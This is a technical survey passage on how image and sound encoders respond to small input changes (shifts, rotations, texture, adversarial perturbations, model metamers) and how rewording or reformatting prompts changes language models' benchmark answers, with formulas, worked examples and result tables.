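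The adversarial row averages three runs, and its class-layout ratio had a standard deviation of 0.020 across them, which is small compared with the differences in the table. The other rows come from single runs, so their variation is unknown. The study also does not compare against several closely related methods, including a direct penalty on the Jacobian.

### Isotropy and participation ratio

Many studies judge an encoder by how evenly its vectors fill the latent space. They calculate the covariance matrix of the vectors for a large set of images and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. Two common summaries are

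$$\text{isotropy} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{d \sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Isotropy is the share of the variance outside the most variable direction. The participation ratio estimates what fraction of the available dimensions the vectors use. With two coordinates whose variances are 9 and 1, isotropy is 0.1 and the participation ratio is 0.61. With equal variances, isotropy is 0.5 and the participation ratio is 1.

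These summaries can detect a representation that has collapsed into a few directions, but they don't depend on which input has which vector. Randomly shuffling the vectors among the images would leave both numbers unchanged, even though it would make the representation useless. The summaries also can't show whether the variance comes from the species of bird or from the camera.

### Which measures predict whether a model binds shapes to positions?

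Chung and Kim tested whether such summaries predict how well an encoder can tell spatial arrangements apart. They gave 26 pretrained vision encoders images of simple shapes, such as a circle to the left of a square. Each encoder had to match an image to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. Some of the wrong candidates contained the same shapes in the wrong positions. The candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the original image counted as the encoder's choice, and guessing would give 25 percent accuracy.

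| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 0.10 |
| Isotropy | 0.11 |
| Isotropy among nearest neighbours | 0.02 |
| Jacobian effective rank | 0.69 |

The number of directions an encoder responds to predicted accuracy fairly well, while the arrangement of the vectors barely predicted it. The Jacobian measure takes 5 to 10 minutes per model on one graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for the others.

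Barlow Twins and VICReg were the most accurate encoders, at 44.6 and 43.6 percent. Only three others beat chance, which was 25 percent. Many of the rest scored far below chance because they tended to match the query to candidates with the right shapes in the wrong places. For DINOv2 and MAE, two widely used encoders, the cosine similarity to the query often exceeded 0.97 for both right and wrong candidates, so their vectors hardly moved when the shapes changed places.

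This is an example of the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, and minimising the norm of the Jacobian wouldn't fix it. But Chung and Kim used only distance-based methods to compare vectors and did not train probes, so some of these encoders may represent the positions in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

The correlation depends heavily on the three most accurate encoders, which all use the ResNet-50 architecture and have high effective ranks. Without them, it falls to about 0.46. Adjusting for parameter count across all 26 encoders lowers it to 0.54. A separate test on natural photographs gives the relationship some support. Among 13 versions of CLIP, effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with the ability to tell a correct caption from a subtly wrong one, and the relationship remained after adjusting for architecture and ordinary classification accuracy.

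A high effective rank does not by itself indicate a good encoder. When the test used random noise as input, untrained networks had an average effective rank of 30.9, close to the method's maximum of 32. Training reduced it in all 26 encoders, to an average of 18.4. This drop would be expected if training removes sensitivity to many input changes, both relevant and irrelevant. Among untrained networks, effective rank didn't predict accuracy.

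Chung and Kim attribute the success of Barlow Twins and VICReg to losses that penalise correlations between coordinates of the representation. Altering an image by a small random amount with covariance $\Sigma$ makes the representation vary with covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, so penalising correlations can push the Jacobian $J$ to respond to more directions. This argument works for VICReg, whose loss includes the covariance. Their derivation for Barlow Twins is less convincing because its loss compares two altered copies of each image, and if the alterations are independent, the $J\Sigma J^\top$ term averages to zero. SwAV, another ResNet-50, had the highest effective rank, although its loss has no such penalty.

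### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA compares two representations of the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain one vector per row, after subtracting the average vector from each. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks and showed that it can identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. CKA is 1 when the two sets of vectors being compared differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

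*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the CKA between two networks that compute the same function can be arbitrarily close to zero. The CKA between toy encoders 1 and 2, which output s and (s, 10n), is about 0.01 if s and n are independent and have variance 1. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly concludes that irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

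CKA can also be close to 1 when two encoders respond very differently to small changes. Suppose one encoder outputs $x$ and another outputs $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so their CKA is above 0.999. But the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. CKA doesn't measure this difference because it compares outputs at a fixed set of inputs, not how each output changes when its input changes slightly.

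Rajput found a similar result on CIFAR-10. In an earlier run, the CKA was 0.91 between the task-only and adversarially trained networks, and 0.88 between the task-only network and the one trained with encoder matching. In the later run, the Jacobian norms of these pairs differed by factors of about 12 and 4, respectively. Chung and Kim found that pairs of encoders with similar representations, as measured by CKA, were no more likely than other pairs to have similar accuracy at matching shapes and positions.

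The CKA between unrelated representations, which is the chance level that Gröger and colleagues corrected for, approaches 1 when the vectors have far more coordinates than there are inputs. Random vectors are then all nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so any two unrelated sets have almost the same pattern of similarities. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version, which can be slightly negative for unrelated representations. The correction removes the bias from the quantities in CKA's formula, but their ratio is still biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

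### Finding the changes on which models disagree

One can look for the input changes that best reveal how models differ, rather than reduce sensitivity to a single number. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) did this for one model at a time by finding the small image distortions to which the model responds most and least. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to several models.

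The sensitivity of model A to a small distortion $u$ is $d_A(u) = \|J_A u\|$. For two models, the method searches for the pair of distortions $u$ and $v$ that maximises

$$\left|\log \frac{d_A(u)}{d_A(v)} - \log \frac{d_B(u)}{d_B(v)}\right|.$$

For example, suppose the Jacobians of two models are diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3). They have the same norm and the same effective rank, but the first model is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second, and the reverse is true of the other model. Distorting each input in turn reveals this difference. The log ratio of a model's sensitivities to the two distortions differs between the models by log 9, or about 2.2. With more than two models, the method picks the two distortions for which this log ratio varies most across the models. Each model's overall scale cancels out of the ratio.

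*Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 26 layers from differently trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet50, two older image classifiers. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in detailed or textured parts of the picture, and ResNet50 to those in smooth parts. This difference remained when the comparison included versions trained on images with altered textures, which was meant to make them rely more on shape. That training changed local sensitivity less than the choice of architecture did.

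Adversarial training had a much larger effect. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the models by training instead of by architecture. The standard networks responded more to distortions that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones responded more to smooth changes of colour and shading around objects. So adversarial training changes which distortions move the representation most, as well as how much it moves overall. This agrees with Rajput's point that the size of the Jacobian is not enough, though it doesn't show that the change in direction caused the worse class layout on CIFAR-10.

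The two distortions are specific to one image, although Feather and colleagues found the same pattern across 100 images and in newly trained copies of both architectures. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani instead looked for distortions that separate two groups of models on many images at once. Their distortions distinguished standard ResNet-18 networks from adversarially trained ones, even on images and networks they had not used in the search.

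CKA was slightly better than the measure of local sensitivity at recognising corresponding layers in separately trained networks, with 94.4 percent accuracy compared with 93.8 percent. Removing the total sensitivity and keeping only its allocation across directions reduced the sensitivity measure's accuracy to 78 percent, so the overall size of the response also helps to identify a layer.

These local methods measure how a representation responds to very small changes in an input. A representation can be stable around every photograph in a test set and still give nearly the same vector to two inputs that look completely different to a person. Researchers look for such pairs by constructing model metamers, artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural input.

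## What image and sound models respond to and what they ignore

Image networks can be too sensitive or too invariant, the two failures that Jacobsen and colleagues distinguished. Moving a photograph by one pixel can change a network's answer, although nobody would notice the move. The same network may give nearly identical vectors to a photograph of a dog and an image that looks like noise.

### Why convolutional networks respond to small shifts

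Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, but most convolutional networks also shrink their grids of features several times to save computation, which breaks the equivariance. They commonly do this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example. Taking the larger value in each pair turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the input by one place gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, which pooling turns into 1 1 1 1. The second output isn't a shifted copy of the first. Their averages also differ (0.5 and 1), so averaging over positions at the end of the network can't remove the difference.

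Max-pooling combines two steps. The first is equivariant and takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, which turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 if the pattern wraps around at the end. The second keeps every other value, and its result depends on where it starts because of aliasing, which also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, and the pooled features change too abruptly to meet this condition.

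Zhang's remedy blurs the values between the two steps. For example, if each value is replaced by a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each), the outputs are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which still differ but now have the same average, 0.75. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove more generally in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that the average of a grid of features doesn't depend on the object's position if the grid contains no frequencies too high for its spacing.

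Without such a precaution, a network is exactly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of the total factor by which it shrinks its input. In InceptionResNetV2, an image network from 2016, that factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

Azulay and Weiss tested two published versions of ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Moving the crop by one pixel diagonally changed the most likely label for 6 percent of images with one version and 14 percent with the other. When they shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 20 and 29 percent. Few training images look like that, which probably explains part of the increase. They argue that training on randomly shifted crops teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to its training images.

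### Shifts in newer encoders

Vision transformers usually shrink the image grid only once, by cutting the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0 percent to 70.9 percent when they chose the most damaging shift of up to six pixels for each image. They then built a version with blurring and a form of attention whose weights come from sums over all positions, which don't change when the image shifts. Its accuracy fell only from 81.8 to 81.3 percent under the worst shift, but training it took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same machine.

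These shifts were cyclic, so pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, new scenery enters instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by moving a crop within a larger photograph. They tested whether the label stayed the same and whether the encoder's nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of photographs that passed under the most damaging shift of each size.

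| Encoder | Same label, 1 pixel | Same neighbour, 1 pixel | Same neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86 | 46 | 10 |
| OpenCLIP | 85 | 57 | 22 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94 | 66 | 29 |
| DINOv2 | 93 | 62 | 27 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 97 | 90 | 55 |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on enormous image collections, but their labels were no more stable than those of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. Some researchers had expected training at that scale to produce robustness without special design. For every encoder, the nearest neighbour changed far more often than the label, because a linear head can give the same label after an embedding moves far enough to change its nearest neighbour.

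The neighbour test is strict, however, because several of the 1,300 candidates may be almost equally close, so a tiny movement of the vector can change which one is nearest. When the one-pixel shift was random instead of the worst one, DINOv2's nearest neighbour stayed the same 85 percent of the time. The results therefore show that searches are unstable, but not that the vectors move far.

Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop by its pixel values, and the encoder receives only the highest-scoring crop. Two shifted copies of a picture usually share that crop and therefore get exactly the same vector. This raised the share of stable neighbours for DINOv2 from 62 to 95 percent but lowered its accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 percent.

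### Rotation, colour and image quality

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, took printed and handwritten characters and compared the vectors that CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and the image encoder of the chat model Qwen2.5-VL produced before and after rotation. Cosine similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2. Some of this sensitivity is useful, since an N turned by 90 degrees becomes a Z. Cosine similarity to the original alone doesn't show whether a rotated letter is still closer to its original than to other letters.

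Dividing by the distance between unrelated images provides such a reference point. Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, did this for seven encoders on microscope images of colon tissue. They flipped and cropped the images, altered their colours or converted them to grey. Altered copies were closer to their originals than unrelated images were. But none of the encoders was fully invariant to any of the changes, even though self-supervised training had rewarded all seven for giving altered copies of an image similar vectors.

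Colour changes moved the vectors further than flips and crops did. H-optimus-0, by far the largest encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, was among the two most sensitive to colour, even though it learned from 500,000 tissue slides. Scanners reproduce colour slightly differently, so this sensitivity may help explain why Grisi and colleagues could tell which medical centre an image came from using an encoder's vectors.

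For the one encoder trained on everyday photographs, an image's representation moved further when Zöllner and colleagues turned the image upside down than when they mirrored it. Everyday scenes have a top and a bottom, so the encoder had learned to preserve vertical orientation, which is a nuisance factor for tissue under a microscope. Zöllner and colleagues did not test whether any of these movements made diagnosis less accurate.

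Researchers usually test how networks handle poor image quality on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage. In Zhang's tests, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 60.6 percent of these images on average, and adding the blur step reduced this to 58.1 percent. On short clips in which a picture gradually rotates, grows, tilts or becomes noisier, the network's label changed between consecutive frames 7.9 percent of the time, or 6.9 percent with the blur step. The blur step was meant only to help with shifts, so these gains suggest that aliasing contributes to other kinds of sensitivity, though apparently not much.

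### Texture and shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, and recorded whether networks and people classified each image by its shape or its texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* raises several objections to this test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The study therefore removed one kind of information at a time, either by smoothing away texture or by cutting the picture into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffling them. Large pieces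 preserve an object's parts but not its overall outline, while small pieces preserve neither. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 |

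The smoothing removed only about half of the texture by the study's own measure, so the first column probably understates how much the networks use it. The last column is stronger evidence. Shuffling 36 pieces leaves the fine texture intact, but ResNet-50 with basic training still lost 72 percent of its accuracy, so texture alone wasn't enough for it. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so training accounts for much of the weakness. What networks rely on also depends on the kind of image. Smoothing did the most harm to networks for satellite images, where texture distinguishes fields from housing, and many medical networks depended heavily on colour.

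### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs for one picture and one model, are the extreme case of excessive sensitivity. They can be too faint to see because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the representation. Suppose one coordinate of a representation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image. The weights are all the same size but vary in sign, and their squares add up to 1. Changing every number by 0.004, up or down at random, typically moves the coordinate by about 0.004. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the coordinate moves by about 1.55, nearly 400 times as far, so a network can be stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

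### How to make a model metamer

All these tests start with a change that people consider irrelevant and check whether the model responds. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did the reverse. They looked for inputs that a model treats as equivalent and checked whether people agree. The procedure has four steps:

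1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record its activations $A$ at a chosen stage.
2. Create a second input of pure random noise and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the second input by gradient descent to reduce $\|A - A'\| / \|A\|$, without changing the network's weights. Repeat this for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's better than those of random pairs of natural inputs do, and if the model gives both inputs the same label.

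The procedure corrects whatever affects the encoder's output and leaves the rest as noise. Suppose an encoder outputs only the sum of two pixels. The natural image is (3, 1), with a sum of 4, and the noise is (0, 2), with a sum of 2. Gradient descent raises both pixels of the noise equally and stops at (1, 3), where the sum matches. The difference between the pixels is still −2, as it was in the noise, whereas in the natural image it is 2.

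In a network that passes information only forward, two inputs with the same activations at one stage also have the same activations at every later stage. The set of metamers for a given input therefore cannot shrink with depth.

### What people recognise

Feather and colleagues asked people to identify each metamer rather than judge whether it looked or sounded identical to the original. They did this because people can notice many differences that don't matter for recognition, such as a change of voice in a spoken word. In the image experiments, participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as bear, boat or clock. In the sound experiments, they heard a two-second clip of speech and identified the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

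Metamers from early stages generally looked or sounded like the originals, and people recognised them, but recognition fell with depth. For ten image networks, five of them trained on datasets larger than the standard version of ImageNet, recognition was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no consistent pattern. Recognition of speech also fell sharply at the late stages of two sound networks. The models still classified the metamers about as accurately as natural inputs, as the procedure requires.

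A late-stage metamer is an example of the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, because replacing a recognisable dog with apparent noise ought to change the network's answer. Such images don't occur in nature, so a network can have this fault and still work well on photographs. The fault matters more when someone uses the activations as a target, for example to clean up a noisy recording. An optimiser could produce a sound that matches the activations of clean speech but that nobody understands.

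### Which kinds of training help

Feather and colleagues repeated the test on four self-supervised image networks, which are trained without labels, and people's recognition again fell towards chance, so labels aren't the cause. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was still low. Their training rewards invariance to particular changes, such as cropping, but the networks also became invariant to changes that nobody had chosen.

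Training on images with altered textures didn't help either. Adversarial training, however, made metamers generated from late layers of both image and sound networks more recognisable, though still much less so than natural inputs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. For sound, adversarially perturbing the cochleagram (loudness at each frequency over time, modelled on the inner ear) helped more than perturbing the raw waveform.

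To test whether fine-grained noise alone made the metamers unrecognisable, Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the procedure. People recognised the smoother metamers more often, but less often than metamers from adversarially trained networks.

### Invariances peculiar to one model

Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on the other models. The other models usually failed to recognise metamers generated from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, the metamers that other models recognised well were also the ones people recognised well.

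This is probably because some invariances are necessary for the task. Any system that recognises dogs must tolerate different poses, so people and other models should still recognise a metamer that differs from its original only in pose. Other invariances are accidental and specific to one network. Suppose network A ignores a certain fine pattern, and its metamer contains a lot of that pattern. Network B and the human eye both respond to the pattern, so neither recognises the dog. After adversarial training, other models recognised the metamers more easily, which suggests that the training removed accidental invariances.

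Recognition by other models is an imperfect test of this, since a model may fail to recognize the metamers simply because it is too sensitive to noise. But that sensitivity can't explain why people also fail to recognize them.

Such accidents can persist through training because most of the patterns that can appear in a metamer never appear in natural images. Individual people may also have invariances that others don't share, but nobody can test this the same way, because that would require access to all the activations and connection strengths in a brain.

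### More recent searches

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for invariances, meaning images that preserve the response of a chosen output unit but move the representation at an earlier stage far from its starting point. Whether these invariances carried over to other viewers depended on the architecture, the stage whose representation was moved, and, for convolutional networks, whether they had been trained for robustness. With a vision transformer, moving the middle or late representations produced more interpretable images than moving the pixels.

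Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, searched for human metamers directly. They gradually changed the features that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 computes from a photograph. After each change, a participant briefly saw the original and the altered picture, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. The computer used the answers to find how far each feature could change before people noticed.

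People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, so Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network resembles human vision less closely in its early layers. They found that the network is too sensitive, responding to changes that people miss. Feather and colleagues found the opposite fault: metamers become unrecognisable at late stages because networks ignore changes that people notice. The findings are compatible, since a network could be too sensitive mainly in its early layers and not sensitive enough mainly in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues' newer evidence comes from a single network, and from features that summarise texture without recording where anything is.

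### Whether the two failures share a cause

The max-pooling example shows both faults. Pooling gives different outputs for the striped input 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and its shifted copy, which should count as the same pattern. But it gives the shifted copy the output 1 1 1 1, the same as for a blank input of all ones. Blurring before discarding values helps with both faults. The outputs for the two striped inputs then have the same average, 0.75, while the output for the blank input averages 1.

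Experiments on a whole network partly support this. Feather and colleagues modified AlexNet to reduce aliasing, which made it more robust to adversarial perturbations. Metamers from its intermediate stages also became much more recognisable, but those from the final stages were barely more recognisable than before.

Other comparisons suggest that adversarial robustness and recognisable metamers have largely separate causes. Across 26 image models, those more robust to adversarial perturbations had more recognisable metamers from late layers, with a correlation of 0.73. But this correlation mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31, which could be chance. Another version of AlexNet, with a first block that imitates the primary visual cortex, was as robust as the version with less aliasing, but its metamers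 were much harder to recognise. Accuracy on damaged images such as those in ImageNet-C did not predict recognisability.

Aliasing can't explain the failure at the final stages, so something else must contribute there. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may keep irrelevant properties rather than discard them. It might represent an object's identity and its pose along separate directions, so that one can be read without losing the other. Training networks on several tasks at once might encourage this. They did not test the idea, but their results with self-supervised networks suggest that training without labels is not enough to produce such a representation.

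## How rewording and reformatting change language models' answers

People can put the same question to a language model in many ways. They can ask "What is the capital of France?" or "Which city is France's capital?", label multiple-choice options with letters or numbers, or leave in a typo. These are meaning-preserving edits, which change the wording or layout but not the question or its correct answer. They are the text equivalent of shifting a photograph by one pixel, and a model's answer should be invariant to them.

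As with image classifiers, tests that compare only answers can understate how far the representation moves. But they measure the changes users notice, and they work on commercial models whose internal vectors outsiders can't see.

### Prompt formats in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed how much formatting alone could matter in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that changed a prompt's formatting but not its question. For example, a prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars. The grammar could replace the colon with another separator, replace the bars with a line break, or write "PASSAGE" in capitals. In a list of options, it could change "(A)" to "[A]", or letters to Roman numerals.

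One study drew ten prompt formats at random for each of 53 tasks and compared the best with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Substantial gaps remained with larger models, more solved examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning (extra training on following instructions).

No format was best for every model, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format.

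Some reported gaps from this period are even larger, but they measure something else. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which also reviews attempts to train the sensitivity away, cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9 percent with its worst prompts, 45 points below its best. Cao and colleagues compared rewordings of each user's request, so the worst wording could differ from one request to the next. Choosing the worst wording separately for each request can push the score far below what any single wording would get. If a model is right 90 percent of the time under each of ten wordings, and its mistakes under different wordings are independent, it gets only 35 percent of the questions right under all ten.

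### How much of the effect came from scoring

For most of their reported results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write anything. Suppose a question offers (A) trout and (B) otter. A model that would have written "The otter is a mammal" may give both letters tiny probabilities, and the larger one doesn't reliably indicate which answer it would have written. Another common method lets the model write a reply but accepts it only if it begins with the expected text. With either method, a format that encourages a different style of reply can lower the score even when the reply is right.

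Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Where they could, they scored replies both by the traditional rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they gave the correct answer and asked whether the reply meant the same thing.

The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the traditional rules, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points and the average accuracy was about 90 percent. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from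 0.30 to 0.92.

Fair scoring doesn't require a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional rules already simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and their results were as stable as the grader's. The improvement was also smaller on harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Models of similar strength can easily swap ranks, so these correlations may reflect small changes in accuracy.

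Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, support the objection with models they trained on either English text or a Spanish translation of it, so that all the models saw the same facts. When scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, the smallest English model got 71.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, and its Spanish counterpart got 66.3 percent. When the two models had to write the answers themselves, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

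The wording of the options strongly affected accuracy. Replacing the correct option with the paraphrase the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy by about 8 points, and doing the same to the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Part of this effect is unavoidable, since the side with more paraphrases has more chances to include a high-probability one. Janeiro and colleagues therefore recommend writing several paraphrases of every option and using the most probable version of each. This reduced the gaps between models trained on the same knowledge to less than one point.

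So the 76-point gap is weak evidence of how often a formatting detail, such as a colon, would have caused a user to receive a wrong answer. But the format did change the probabilities, and therefore the representations.

### Steady averages can hide changing answers

Fairer scoring makes average accuracy much steadier, but the average is a poor measure of invariance. Suppose a test has 100 questions. With one wording, a model gets questions 1 to 80 right, and with another it gets questions 21 to 100 right. Its accuracy is 80 percent both times, yet rewording changed the result on 40 questions.

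Data from Hua and colleagues can reveal such changes. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions graded the same under every template, whether right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80 |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52 |
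| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88 |
| All six together | both | 73 |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on 27 percent of the questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or vice versa, and on GPQA this happened for nearly half of the questions.

The test is strict, because one odd result among 12 counts as disagreement. A small model may also be guessing on many GPQA questions. If it guessed at random among four options, the chance that all 12 guesses would be right or all 12 wrong is about 3 percent. High agreement can be misleading too, because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that doesn't know a fact will be consistently wrong.

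In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing questions usually changed accuracy only modestly. For some models and tasks, though, the results under different wordings disagreed on more than 23 percent of questions.

### Rewording compared with asking again

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of the disagreement between wordings might therefore be chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, separated the effect of wording from chance. They used seven wordings of each question in three question sets and drew five answers to each wording from four models.

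The researchers instructed a language model to generate the wordings by varying the sentence structure or tone. They discarded those too close to the original and had other models check that the rest were requests for the same thing. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they examined.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2 percent across wordings and 6.6 percent for one wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model was right on only about 1 percent of the questions, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

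The 17.2 percent includes some chance, because each answer to a different wording is also a random draw. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time under one wording of a question and 50 percent under another. Two answers to the first wording disagree 18 percent of the time and two answers to the second disagree 50 percent of the time, which averages 34 percent. One answer from each wording disagrees 50 percent of the time. In general, let $p$ be the chance of a right answer under a randomly chosen wording and $\bar p$ its average over wordings. Then

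$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{different wordings}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)]}_{\text{same wording}} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

For Qwen-3 8B the difference is 0.106, so the variance is 0.053 and the standard deviation is about 0.23. Rewording a TruthfulQA question typically changes this model's chance of answering correctly by about 23 percentage points, though the effect is surely much larger on some questions than on others.

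Rewording still affected correctness when the models always took the most probable next word. Correctness differed between wordings in up to 16.4 percent of cases. Repeated runs of the same wording differed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent, because the hardware and software don't perform every calculation identically.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gives an extreme example with more capable models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of gene statistics and had to list the top 20 genes. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical lists. The overlap between lists from two similar prompts, measured as the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (about 17 shared genes in lists of 20), 0.08 for Gemini 3 (about 3) and 1.00 for Claude (all 20).

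One of the two prompts emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so a careful human might also have given different lists. Consistency didn't guarantee quality. In another ranking task in the same study, Claude named 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

### Two models with the same average

Faghih and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on six benchmarks with more than twenty models. For each question, they measured the share $A$ of wordings under which a model was right. If someone asks a question in $k$ independently chosen wordings, the chances of at least one right answer and of nothing but right answers are

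$$1-(1-A)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad A^k.$$

Two models can have the same average accuracy of 60 percent but respond differently to rewording. Suppose one is always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the rest, while the other is right under 60 percent of the wordings of every question. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model gets all five right on 60 percent of questions and none right on the rest. The second gets at least one right on 99 percent of questions but all five right on only 8 percent. The second model is therefore better if a person or program can check the answers and try again, but the first is better if nobody will notice a mistake.

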